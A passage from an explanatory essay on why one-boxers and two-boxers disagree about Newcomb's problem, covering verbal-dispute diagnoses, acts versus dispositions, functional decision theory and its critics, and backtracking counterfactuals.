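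A more exact version makes the player a computer program. The predictor reads the program's source code, runs a copy on the same inputs, and fills the opaque box according to the copy's output. The original then runs, and its inputs include an accurate description of the setup. This version supplies the probabilities Levi said were missing, since the forecast matches the choice with probability 1 whichever choice the program makes. The program can also inspect the mechanism, so it has no reason to suspect a trick.

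Huttegger's models do not fit this player easily. His deliberator comes to think that taking one box at the last moment would not be evidence that the predictor forecast one-boxing. The program has no reason to think this, because the copy would also have taken one box at the last moment.

thiagovscoelho would answer that no real decision is left in such a case. On that argument, if the mechanism linking forecast and choice bypasses deliberation, the player has nothing to decide. If deliberation does determine the choice, the player cannot know that the forecast will match without first knowing what she will choose. But the program's deliberation determines its choice, and the copy's deliberation determined the forecast in the same way. The program can know in advance that two runs of the same code on the same inputs will give the same output, even before it knows what the output will be.

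Both arguments from 1969 apply to the program unchanged. The copy finished running before the original started, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever that box holds. But every program that takes only the opaque box finds the million in it.

Specialists who accept stipulations nearly this strict still disagree. James Joyce, who defends CDT in the 2018 collection, requires the player to be certain that she will perform an act if and only if she was earlier in a corresponding brain state, and to believe that the forecast correlates with that brain state. Ahmed, the book's editor, argues in it that one-boxers' greater wealth still counts in their favor after controlling for opportunities. According to Spencer, every contributor except Bermúdez argues or assumes that Newcomb problems are possible.

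The claim that the problem is badly posed explains more of the disagreement among casual readers, who may doubt the setup or imagine that their choice influences the boxes, than among specialists. It may also help explain why, among philosophers who take a side, one-boxing is about twice as common outside decision theory as within it. People who study decision theory learn to accept the stipulation that the choice does not affect the contents, and some who had doubted it would then switch to two-boxing. This cannot explain why some specialists accept the stipulation and still choose one box.

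## The view that the two sides mean different things by "rational"

Specialists who accept every stipulation of the problem may still use "rational" in different senses. On this view, two-boxers who call two-boxing rational mean that it causes the better result, while one-boxers who call one-boxing rational mean that people who do it can expect to end up richer. Both claims are true, and the two sides agree about who gets rich and what causes what. They disagree only about which act should be called rational.

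Lewis named the two senses in 1981. An act is V-rational if it maximizes V, the evidential formula, and U-rational if it maximizes U, the causal one. He also wrote that one-boxers rely on indicative conditionals, such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers rely on counterfactual ones, such as "if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand". A person can believe both conditionals without contradiction.

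Some writers define "rational" in a way that already settles Newcomb's problem. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the developers of FDT, who defines rationality partly by the principle that a rational person never has reason to envy other people's "mere choices". Two-boxers do have reason to envy one-boxers, so by this definition two-boxing cannot be rational. The definition also makes Lewis's remark that the riches were "reserved for the irrational" sound absurd, though by his own definition the remark simply describes the game.

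### Chalmers's test

David Chalmers, who ran the PhilPapers surveys with Bourget, proposed in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) that a dispute is verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. His opening example, from William James, is a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once the parties distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to disagree about.

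People often can't define their words well enough to see whether they mean the same thing. Chalmers therefore proposes a method that needs no definitions:

1. Ban the contested word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and whose settlement would settle the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal. If there is none, it is verbal, unless the ban has left the language without the words needed to state the disagreement.

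Chalmers tries banning the disputed term in the debate over free will. One philosopher holds that free will is compatible with determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, and another denies it. Without the term "free will", they may still disagree about whether anyone could be morally responsible in a deterministic world, in which case their dispute is about more than the word. Another pair may agree about exactly how much responsibility determinism allows, in which case their dispute was only about the word. Whether a dispute is verbal therefore depends on the people as well as the question, and a dispute can be partly verbal.

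### Newcomb's problem without the word

With "rational", "irrational" and "reasonable" banned, a typical one-boxer who follows EDT and a typical two-boxer who follows CDT can both accept these sentences:

- The predictor has already filled the opaque box, and nothing the player does now will change its contents.
- Nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1,000,000, and nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000.
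- Whatever the opaque box holds, a player who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than she would have got by taking one.
- News that a player has taken one box is good news about her winnings.
- A person who could decide, before the forecast, what kind of chooser to be would end up richer as a one-boxer.
- One-boxing maximizes V, and two-boxing maximizes U.

Some one-boxers would refuse to sign the statement. Price and Liu, who think the player should regard her choice as causing the forecast, reject its first sentence. They disagree with CDT about causation, and would still disagree if nobody used the word "rational". The same is true of the difference described in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), a game theory paper that calls one-boxers and two-boxers rational "in two different ways". Both kinds of player in that paper maximize their winnings as well as logic allows, but they differ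 in whether they assume that the prediction is correlated with the decision. The word "rational" means much the same for both.

For people who accept the whole list, the ban does dissolve one old argument. Gibbard and Harper concluded that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis asked whether one-boxers had to agree, whatever they meant by "irrationality", and concluded that they did not.

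In his proof, the predictor changes its policy and leaves the million only for players it expects to make the V-irrational choice. Suppose one-boxing is the V-irrational choice. Then one-boxers find the million, so taking one box is excellent evidence of getting it. That makes one-boxing V-rational, which contradicts the supposition. The same contradiction follows if two-boxing is the V-irrational choice. If the two are tied, neither is V-irrational and the predictor never leaves the million. But then taking both boxes is better by $1,000, so they are not tied. No predictor can carry out this policy if the players know about it.

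Lewis called the result "a standoff", because each side could consistently keep its own view of the moral. But the standoff depends on using "rational" without saying which sense is meant. Once the senses are separated, the moral is no longer in dispute, because both sides can accept that a predictor can enrich people for U-irrational choices but cannot, except by surprise, enrich people for V-irrational ones.

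*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which defends FDT, objects to a similar use of the word "rational". It grants that someone can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory, such as one that picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. But it argues that two-boxers who dismiss a new theory's success by saying that the problem "rewards irrationality" have assumed what they need to prove. The predictor considers only which boxes a player will take, not how she decides. The paper says instead that the problem "punishes two-boxers", a description that a two-boxer can accept and still take both boxes.

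### Three questions that remain

The simplest candidate for a remaining disagreement is over the question "What should I do?" Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, frames the whole conflict as whether we should act only for the sake of what we might bring about, or whether it is enough that our act is highly correlated with something desirable. That question doesn't contain the word "rational", and the two camps answer it differently. The disagreement also meets Chalmers's second condition, because if a one-boxer and a two-boxer came to agree that the player should take both boxes, they would have little reason to go on disputing which choice was rational.

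The two sides would also give a friend different advice, so they disagree about more than the word "rational". Suppose the predictor has filled the boxes, and a friend who wants the money and doesn't care whether anyone calls her rational asks which to take. If the dispute were only about a word, a two-boxer could tell her that decision theorists call taking both rational, but that she should take one if she wants to be rich. Followers of CDT would instead tell her to take both, because they think she will leave with $1,000 more than she would have otherwise. A one-boxer would tell her to leave the $1,000 behind.

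If the friend asks for advice before the predictor has studied her, both camps can tell her to become a one-boxer if she can. *Why one-box?*, a LessWrong discussion, opens by conceding this on behalf of two-boxers and proposing that they judge decisions while one-boxers judge types of agent. People who don't specify when the friend asks may seem to agree or disagree when they are answering different questions.

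In the same discussion, a commenter replaces the million dollars with your daughter's life. The commenter would take one box without hesitation, even without a theory that supported the choice. The discussion's author, who does not claim to be a two-boxer, answers on behalf of two-boxers that the daughter's survival depends on what kind of person the parent was when the predictor made its forecast. A parent who cannot change that now is not obviously irrational to use whatever influence is left by taking both boxes. The commenter replies that two-boxers are then willing to let their daughters die over a hair-splitting distinction.

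This version forces both sides to say what they would do, but it is a poor test of the theories. Only $1,000 is set against a child's life, so a parent who follows CDT may take one box out of a slight suspicion that the choice affects the contents, without accepting EDT. A fairer version would put the same good in both boxes, say medicine for 900 children in the transparent box and for 1,000 in the opaque one. As with the sure prize of $900,000, a slight suspicion would no longer lead a follower of CDT to take one box, while EDT would still recommend it with a 99% predictor. Nobody could attribute the disagreement to vocabulary, since followers of the two theories would get medicine to different numbers of children.

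These questions make a strong case that the dispute is real. An argument about the squirrel doesn't require anyone to act, but Newcomb's player has to take one box or two, and defining "rational" doesn't settle which. Chalmers notes that money can depend on a merely verbal question too, as when someone offers a prize that pays only if the man goes round the squirrel. The parties could then settle the matter by finding out how people use the phrase. Newcomb's player can't settle her choice that way. Even if every dictionary defined "rational" as V-rational, Lewis could have called himself irrational and still taken both boxes.

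### Whether "should" is ambiguous as well

A defender of the verbal view can reply that "should" has the same two senses. A person "V-should" choose the act that would be the best news, and "U-should" choose the act that would have the best results. Both sides then agree that the player V-should take one box and U-should take both. The same reply applies to advice, because "take both" only expresses a U-should. Asking "Which act is better for her?" instead doesn't avoid the ambiguity, since if she takes one box she is better off than players who take both, and if she takes both she is better off than if she had taken one.

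Once every such word is banned, the two sides seem to have no sentence left to disagree about. By step 3 of the test, either the dispute was verbal or the remaining vocabulary is too limited to express it. Chalmers discusses the same situation in ethics. A Kantian, who judges acts by whether they respect duties, and a consequentialist, who judges them by their results, disagree about which acts are right. Without the word "right", they still disagree about what people ought to do. Without "ought" as well, they may agree on every remaining fact about an act but still disagree about whether to call it right. Chalmers thinks they have then reached what he calls bedrock, a real dispute about a concept so basic that no simpler terms can make it clearer.

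Gibbard (2007), one of the founders of CDT, similarly holds that people can agree on all the empirical facts, understand the moral concepts, and still disagree about morality. A causal decision theorist who thinks this could naturally say the same about the player's "should".

Anyone pressed in an argument can claim to have reached bedrock, so the claim needs support. Chalmers says philosophers can make it only rarely. If two people agree on everything else about a vehicle but disagree about whether it is a car, their dispute is verbal, even if they insist that it is about what cars really are. He has no sure way to tell bedrock disputes from verbal ones, but one familiar tool is the open question. A player who accepts that one-boxing is V-rational and two-boxing is U-rational can still ask what to do, and both camps understand her question. Someone who knows exactly how the man moved relative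 to the squirrel has no comparable question left.

Chalmers counts certain moral and epistemic "oughts" among his candidates for bedrock concepts, though he doesn't discuss Newcomb's problem. The "ought" that applies to a person who simply wants money is slightly different, and a sceptic could deny that it is bedrock. On that view, "ought" always means "ought by some standard", and the player's further question has no content. The verbal diagnosis would then become the claim that there are several standards of rationality and no fact about which is correct.

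If the player's "ought" is bedrock, a common argument for the verbal view also fails. It holds that we should interpret speakers so that most of what they say is true, and therefore that informed people who keep calling one-boxing rational must mean something that is true of one-boxing. Chalmers accepts interpreting people this way for a phrase like "going round", whose content depends on how people connect it with other words. He rejects it for bedrock words, because two people can share a bedrock concept and apply it in opposite ways.

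### Why specialists go on arguing

Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. By 1981 Lewis had given decision theorists the means to do that. He had separated the two senses of "rational" and used the new terms to state what each side believed, which is more or less what Chalmers later recommended. Yet Lewis went on defending taking both boxes, and so did many others who knew both formulas.

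The 2020 survey supports the same conclusion. It asked "one box or two boxes?" without using the word "rational", and PhilPapers also let people answer that they accepted both options, that the question was too unclear to answer, or that there was no fact of the matter. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on LessWrong, reports that 21% of 48 decision theorists favored one box and 73% favored two. About 6%, or three people, gave any other answer, compared with 31% of philosophers as a whole. So the people best placed to notice an ambiguity were less likely than philosophers as a whole to give an answer other than one box or two. The evidence is limited, because a philosopher who thinks the problem rests on a confusion is less likely to specialize in it.

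The verbal view works better as a partial explanation. It accounts for why the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument so rarely persuades anyone, and why the members of one forum, who define rationality as winning, find two-boxing baffling.

A defender of this view could also say that philosophers want their own theory to be called the theory of rationality, just as astronomers cared whether Pluto would still be called a planet. Chalmers regards the argument about Pluto as a dispute over how people ought to use a word, and such disputes can last among people who know all the facts. But astronomers on both sides would aim a space probe at the same point in the sky, whereas one-boxers and two-boxers would make different choices when faced with the same boxes.

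## The view that one side judges acts and the other judges dispositions

Two people can use "rational" in the same sense and still disagree because they apply it to different things. A driver who runs a red light on an empty road saves half a minute and harms nobody, but a habit of running red lights is likely to end in a crash. Someone who asks whether the driver was sensible could be asking about that one crossing or about the habit. Similarly, two-boxers may be judging the act of taking the boxes after the predictor has filled them, while many one-boxers judge the disposition, policy or procedure that leads to the act. The predictor based its forecast on that disposition.

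Philosophers also draw this distinction outside Newcomb's problem. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that separate evaluating actions from evaluating ways of deliberating. According to these arguments, a person can rationally follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads her to act against her present preferences.

### The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument

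One-boxers like to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Spelled out as an argument, the taunt runs like this:

1. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000.
2. Everybody can work this out before playing, including followers of CDT.
3. The players want only money, so a way of choosing that foreseeably brings in less of it is a worse way to choose.
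4. Two-boxing is therefore irrational.

Gibbard and Harper answered in 1978 that the predictor rewards irrationality. Lewis agreed, and wrote that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because the predictor had already decided that. Lewis suggested the word "pre-rewarded" to avoid implying that the irrational act causes the reward.

A count of players illustrates Lewis's point. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers play, and the predictor is right about 990 of each. Among the 1,000 players whose opaque box was full, 990 one-boxers got $1,000,000 and 10 two-boxers got $1,001,000. Among the 1,000 whose opaque box was empty, 10 one-boxers got nothing and 990 two-boxers got $1,000. Two-boxers did better in both groups, and one-boxers had the higher average only because far more of them faced full boxes.

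One-boxers can reply that the predictor filled their boxes because of the kind of choosers they are. This reply moves the discussion from the act to the disposition.

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) thinks people who judge acts by their effects should accept that rational agents end up worse off in Newcomb's problem, since the predictor pays for predicted one-boxing and not for irrationality as such.

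Other philosophers doubt that the taunt can settle anything. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain’t evidentialists rich?*, argues that for almost any two theories there is a case where the first does better on average and another where the second does. He describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Bales also concludes, in *Richness and rationality*, that the taunt fails to resolve the debate.

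### Wishing to be a one-boxer

Joyce went further than Lewis in a 1999 book defending CDT. In his version of the problem, a psychologist who knows the player well offers her a $1,000 bill on Monday. On the previous Friday, he deposited $1,000,000 in her bank account if he expected her to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected her to accept it. One player, Rachel, accepts the bill and gets only $1,000, while another, Irene, refuses it and has the $1,000,000. Joyce says Rachel can and should admit that she wishes she were the type to refuse. But in his view, this is a wish for the options Irene had, and Rachel can still think that anyone offered the bill should take it.

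Her concession seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's principle that a rational person never envies another's "mere choices". Chappell replies in the post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* that Rachel does not envy Irene's choice. She would like to have had Irene's disposition on Friday, so that the psychologist made the deposit, and then to have surprised everyone by taking the bill on Monday.

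Elga's short play *Newcomb University* (2020) makes the same point with electric shocks. A building has outlets that scan the brains of passers-by. If an outlet predicts that a person will touch it, it shocks her when she does and gives her a slightly worse shock when she doesn't. If it predicts that she won't touch it, it never shocks her, and it plays a pleasant melody if she does touch it. Touching is better whatever the outlet has predicted, so Professor Causey touches every outlet he passes and gets a shock every time, while freshmen and cats walk past unharmed.

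Elga notes that causal decision theorists can reply that anyone who expects to pass many such outlets should become someone who leaves them alone. Causey may be foolish not to do this, or to keep working in that building, but that is a criticism of his earlier decisions and does not show that he is wrong to touch the outlet once it has scanned him.

### Theories that put the disposition first

Some philosophers do not separate the two judgments, and hold that if a disposition is the best one to have, acting on it is rational too. The best-known early version of this view is David Gauthier's, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He was mainly interested in bargaining, where people who reliably keep agreements get offers that others do not, and he called a person with the right disposition a constrained maximizer. Greene restates the idea as a general rule that if the best plan at an earlier time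 includes doing A later, one should do A when the time comes.

Gauthier's rule does not specify which earlier time the player should use, and in Newcomb's problem its verdict depends on that time. Before the forecast, the best plan is to take one box, and after it the best plan is to take both. Gauthier later retreated to a weaker rule, on which a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. This rule still supports keeping a promise at a loss when the promise has already brought a larger benefit, but it does not support carrying out a failed threat at a loss.

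Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to plans she has actually made, so the time that matters is when she made the plan. If she hears about the game before the forecast is made, she resolves to take one box and later does so. But in the usual story she first hears of the forecast when she is standing in front of the boxes. She has made no resolution, so under McClennen's theory she should take both.

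Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory (2010) replaces actual commitments with hypothetical ones. A player should act on the strategy she would have bound herself to from the standpoint of her initial probabilities, the ones she would have before any evidence. In symbols:

CoEU(C) = Σ ic(w : C) × u(w)

C is a complete strategy that specifies an act for every decision problem, w is a possible world, ic stands for the initial probabilities, and the colon marks the link between a strategy and a world. Meacham leaves open whether that link is causal or evidential.

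Greene finds problems with both readings of the theory. On the evidential reading, it recommends not smoking when a gene causes both smoking and cancer, which he considers a clear mistake. On the causal reading, binding oneself to one-boxing helps only if the predictor has not yet made the forecast. If the predictor made it at noon on July 1, 2017, the player has to estimate, with no evidence about anything, the probability that she is living before that moment. With the usual prizes, the theory recommends taking both boxes if that probability is below about 0.001. Greene doubts that such a probability can be specified.

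His own proposal is to test decision theories as a pharmacologist would, by changing one thing, the independent variable, and observing the effects. In Joyce's story, an experimenter could vary the act by holding Friday's deposit fixed and having some people accept the bill and others refuse. The experimenter would find that accepting is always worth $1,000. Or the experimenter could vary the decision theory by giving people different ones before Friday. Those whose theory tells them to refuse would tend to get the million.

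Both experiments measure causal effects, and both results are correct. Greene gives the clearest version of this diagnosis, concluding that the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is best seen as one about which variable to test. He prefers to test theories because he finds it odd for a person to do worse because she is rational when her beliefs are accurate and she has unlimited time to think.

Greene's test excludes rewards for holding a particular theory. A demon who kills followers of CDT does not discredit CDT, just as someone who poisons patients taking a drug does not discredit the drug. The test also excludes some Newcomb problems. If the predictor made its forecast before the player was born, her decision theory had no effect on it, and he says an experiment on such a case would not test her decision-making.

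### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory can recommend one-boxing even in that case, because it does not require the player's theory to have caused the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and gives out an act. A player who follows FDT reasons in these steps:

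1. She considers the procedure she is using to make this decision.
2. For each available act, she supposes that the procedure outputs that act.
3. She works out what else would then be different. This includes her own behavior and anything that depends on the same procedure, such as a forecast based on an accurate model of it.
4. She keeps everything else fixed, and chooses the act whose supposed outcome is best.

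With O for the possible outcomes, the quantity she maximizes is:

F(A) = Σ P(if this procedure output A, O would result) × u(O)

Yudkowsky and Soares explain step 3 with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both work properly and are adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to suppose that one shows a different answer while the other still shows 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is only a correlation, since painting one green would leave the other pink.

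In the standard problem, FDT gives the same expected values as EDT and recommends taking one box. The two theories give different recommendations in the smoking gene problem. A gene does not model anyone's reasoning, so whether a person has it does not depend on the output of her decision procedure, and FDT recommends smoking if she enjoys it.

The difference between a gene and a predictor also matters to a follower of CDT who can commit herself in advance. If she could make a binding promise before the forecast to take one box, she would, but she would refuse to make a binding promise not to smoke, because it would do nothing to prevent cancer. FDT recommends acting as she would have promised to act, even if she never had the chance to promise.

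An earlier draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* traces FDT to Yudkowsky's "timeless" and Wei Dai's "updateless" decision theories. The idea reached academic philosophy when Levinstein and Soares (2020) published that paper in the Journal of Philosophy.

FDT is unfinished because nobody has a satisfactory general account of what would follow if a procedure gave a different output from the one it in fact gives. If a procedure outputs "one box" for a given input, it does so as a matter of mathematics, so supposing that it outputs "two boxes" is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 add up to something other than 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they consider it a technical problem, since mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that may turn out to be impossible.

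### When the player can see the million

Gibbard and Harper also described a variant in which the player learns what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. In the usual version today, both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicted that the player would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing both boxes full. The player sees that the second box contains the $1,000,000.

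CDT still recommends taking both boxes. EDT now does too, because the player knows the million is there whatever she does. Taking both is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000.

FDT still recommends one box. With a 99% predictor, and a player who would take both boxes if she found the second one empty, the calculation is:

- If the procedure outputs "one box" on seeing the million: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
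- If it outputs "two boxes" on seeing the million: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The second line includes the 99% chance that a player with that procedure would have found an empty box. Including that chance seems absurd to a two-boxer, because she can see that the box is full. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius called people who take one box here "insane".

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the variant with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy finds a person dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if convinced she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once in the city, the traveler gains nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT both advise against it, and travelers who follow them mostly die in the desert. Many people think the traveler should pay but that a player who sees the million should take both boxes, although the two cases have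 the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the story's moral overtones may explain the difference. Two-boxers can use that suggestion too, since a traveler who feels bound to repay her rescuer has a reason to pay unrelated to prediction.

The transparent boxes help separate two questions: whether to judge acts or procedures, and whether to judge them by their effects or as evidence. The table gives the answer for each of the four combinations. These answers assume that the player could have adopted her procedure before the forecast, and that the tickle defence fails.

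| What the theory judges | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Smoking gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, by their effects (CDT) | Two boxes | Two boxes | Smoke |
| Acts, as evidence (EDT) | One box | Two boxes | Don't smoke |
| Procedures, by their effects | One box | One box | Smoke |
| Procedures, as evidence | One box | One box | Don't smoke |

No two rows are the same, so neither question reduces to the other. FDT gives the same answers as the third row. These differences are hard to see in the original problem because three of the four rows lead to taking one box there.

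The variant also shows that the taunt applies to EDT. A follower of EDT takes one box if she can't see inside and both if she can. If a good predictor forecasts what she will actually do, she can expect $990,000 with a blindfold on and $11,000 without it, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. In Elga's play, an evidential decision theorist covers her ears and shouts "LA LA LA LA" to avoid hearing a fact that would change her decision.

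### MacAskill's criticism of functional decision theory

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which the philosopher William MacAskill published on LessWrong in 2019, is the best-known attack on FDT. In its main example, a player must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying that it predicted Right. The player is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

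Under FDT, she should take Left and burn, because if her procedure output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, and there would be no bomb. Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the one that is best for her.

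Abram Demski, a researcher who works on theories like FDT, defended FDT's advice in the comments. He judges a way of choosing by its expected result before the player learns what is in the boxes. Someone who would take Left almost never meets a bomb and pays nothing, while someone who would take Right almost always pays $100. Left is the better policy unless the player values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. Demski compares a player who sees the bomb and complains to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet foolish.

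His answer is consistent but will not persuade anyone who shares MacAskill's starting point. Unlike the gambler, who cannot take back the bet, the player can still pay $100 and live. Another commenter on MacAskill's post, otherwise sympathetic to such theories, pointed out that if the simulation also saw a bomb, the player cannot tell whether she is the simulation. A player who cares only about herself would still reason that her choice matters only if she is the real person, and take Right. The commenter thought this was a real difficulty for applying the theory to humans.

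MacAskill also objects that a predictor need not model the player's reasoning. It might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would apparently treat that as mere correlation and recommend taking both, although recommending one box was supposed to count in its favor. Demski partly accepts the objection, since he is not sure that one-boxing is right when the predictor uses such crude methods.

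Another objection is about what it means for two things to run the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and shows none wherever the ordinary one shows a minus sign. If the minus sign means "positive" in that country, the two calculators do the same sum, and otherwise they do different ones. He thinks the calculators' physical workings alone don't settle which is true, and that FDT's advice therefore depends on an arbitrary interpretation. Demski replies that anyone who thinks a mind is a kind of computation already needs facts about which computation a physical system is running.

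### Whether both sides could be right

If this diagnosis were complete, everyone could agree that two-boxing is the better act and one-boxing the better disposition. MacAskill proposes almost this settlement. He would apply CDT to everything separately, so the right act and the right kind of person to be are each the one with the best expected effects. A person can then have a rational disposition that leads her to an irrational act. A 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, offers something similar from the other side. It treats the pull toward FDT's answers as something like cooperating with one's past self, which it places outside decision theory.

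Yudkowsky and Soares reject this way of settling the dispute. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had. CDT also implies that its followers should stop using it for future problems of this kind, and they think a correct theory of rational choice would recommend itself. They report that Joyce and Burgess see nothing irrational in that inconsistency. Demski similarly replies to MacAskill that separating the levels is fine, but that followers of CDT or EDT would often choose FDT if they could choose a procedure for later problems, while followers of FDT would keep it.

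Chappell varies a story of Parfit's to argue against inferring that an act is rational because the disposition behind it is. Tom always carries out his threats, whatever the cost to himself. He straps on a bomb and makes his neighbor Joe shine his shoes. Joe then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, and Tom, who can see this, leaves him alone. One day Tom slips up and threatens him anyway, Joe ignores the threat, and both die. Taking the pill was sensible, but Chappell thinks ignoring that threat was disastrously foolish.

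FDT sometimes recommends giving in to a threat. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer who threatens to release a secret, which would cost the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She makes the threat only when she predicts that the victim will pay. A victim who always pays loses $1,000 each time, while one who never pays loses $1,000,000 whenever she mistakenly expects payment. FDT therefore recommends refusing if such mistakes happen less than 0.1% of the time and paying if they happen more often.

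But a victim who follows FDT and meets one of those rare mistakes still loses the $1,000,000 to save $1,000. A philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal considers this insane, because by the time the victim chooses, it is too late to avoid the blackmail. The referee, who published the objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*, admits, "Neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises."

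The referee adds that FDT agents do not always fare better than CDT agents. In one example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. He values his existence, so FDT recommends that he have children. Followers of CDT in his position stay childless and live better. The referee also suggests that if selfish agents do badly in a world like ours, one can change what they care about. Causal decision theorists who feel pride or concern for others will refuse blackmail and cooperate without a new theory.

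The distinction between acts and dispositions resolves only part of the dispute. Many people on both sides accept that the two can be judged separately. They still disagree about whether the merits of a procedure give a person reason to perform the act it recommends when a different act would now leave her better off. Someone facing the boxes can only choose an act, and the two judgments support different choices.

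This view fits some one-boxers better than others. MacAskill wrote his critique because many people in the LessWrong community took FDT seriously and academic decision theorists mostly did not. FDT's popularity there helps explain why nine in ten of the forum's members who picked an answer chose one box. It explains much less about specialists, a minority of whom chose one box long before FDT existed. Many of those specialists follow EDT, which judges acts, like CDT.

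An evidential one-boxer can use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument without mentioning dispositions. In Greene's terms, she runs the experiment on acts but lets the forecast vary with the act, since she wants to know how much money is associated with each one. The causal two-boxer also runs it on acts but holds the forecast fixed. They disagree only about whether the player may treat the forecast as settled when she compares her options.

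## The view that the two sides disagree about causation and control

Some philosophers think one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether the player may treat the forecast as settled because they disagree about what a person controls. On this view, the two sides have different ideas of causation, or of how far the past is outside a person's control.

Philosophers have argued about causation for much longer than they have argued about Newcomb's problem. If the disagreement over Newcomb's problem depends on the one about causation, its persistence is not surprising.

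### Two readings of one sentence

Suppose a player is about to take both boxes and the opaque box is empty. Is it true that if the player took only the opaque box, the million would be there?

Consider a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty. The claim that she would have won $1 million if she had taken only that box is false on one reading, which changes her choice but keeps everything before it the same. The box would still be empty, so she would leave with nothing.

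On the other reading, we reason backward from the choice to whatever would have led to it. If she took one box, she would have been the kind of person who takes one box, the predictor would have noticed, and the million would be there. Philosophers call this a backtracking reading because it lets the past vary with the act.

Both readings occur in ordinary speech, and each sounds fine until someone compares them. Lewis used an example from the philosopher P. B. Downing in which Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask so soon after a quarrel. If he asked today, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is generous when he isn't angry, would help him.

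Gibbard and Harper's causal formula gives different recommendations on the two readings. If the past is held fixed, two-boxing yields $1,000 more. If backtracking is allowed and the predictor is 99% accurate, the million is 99% likely to be there if the chooser took one box and 1% likely if she took both, so the formula gives the same figures as the evidential calculation and favors one-boxing. A one-boxer and a two-boxer could therefore both accept "do what would have the best results" and still choose differently.

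### Lewis's case for holding the past fixed

Lewis thought the fixed-past reading was the normal one. He argued in 1979 that backtracking needs a special context and that speakers tend to mark it with awkward phrases such as "there would have to have been".

Lewis also had a theory of why the normal reading works as it does. To evaluate a conditional, he looked at the possible worlds most like ours in which the "if" part is true. If the player in fact takes both boxes, the closest worlds in which she takes one match ours perfectly until just before the choice. Then a small miracle, meaning a tiny violation of our laws of nature such as a few extra neurons firing, leads her to take one box. If our world is deterministic, a world without the violation would need a different past all the way back. Lewis judged that a small miracle would be a smaller departure from the actual world than an entirely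 different past.

Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings a storm. On a backtracking reading, if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure would have been higher and no storm would have come. A definition of causation that allowed such conditionals would imply that the barometer's fall caused the storm. Lewis therefore defined causation with conditionals that hold the past fixed, and in 1981 he put the same restriction on his decision theory.

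This is a strong argument about what "cause" means but a weaker one about what to do. Lewis looked for standards of similarity that would yield the conditionals people already accept, and did not derive those standards from anything more basic. Appealing to them therefore won't persuade someone who accepts those conditionals in ordinary life but doubts that the conditionals are the right guide when a reliable predictor is involved.

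### Horgan's defence of backtracking

In 1981 Terence Horgan granted that the standard and backtracking readings of counterfactuals are both legitimate, and that the argument for taking two boxes is sound on the standard reading. But he argued that a player facing this predictor should use the backtracking reading when deliberating.

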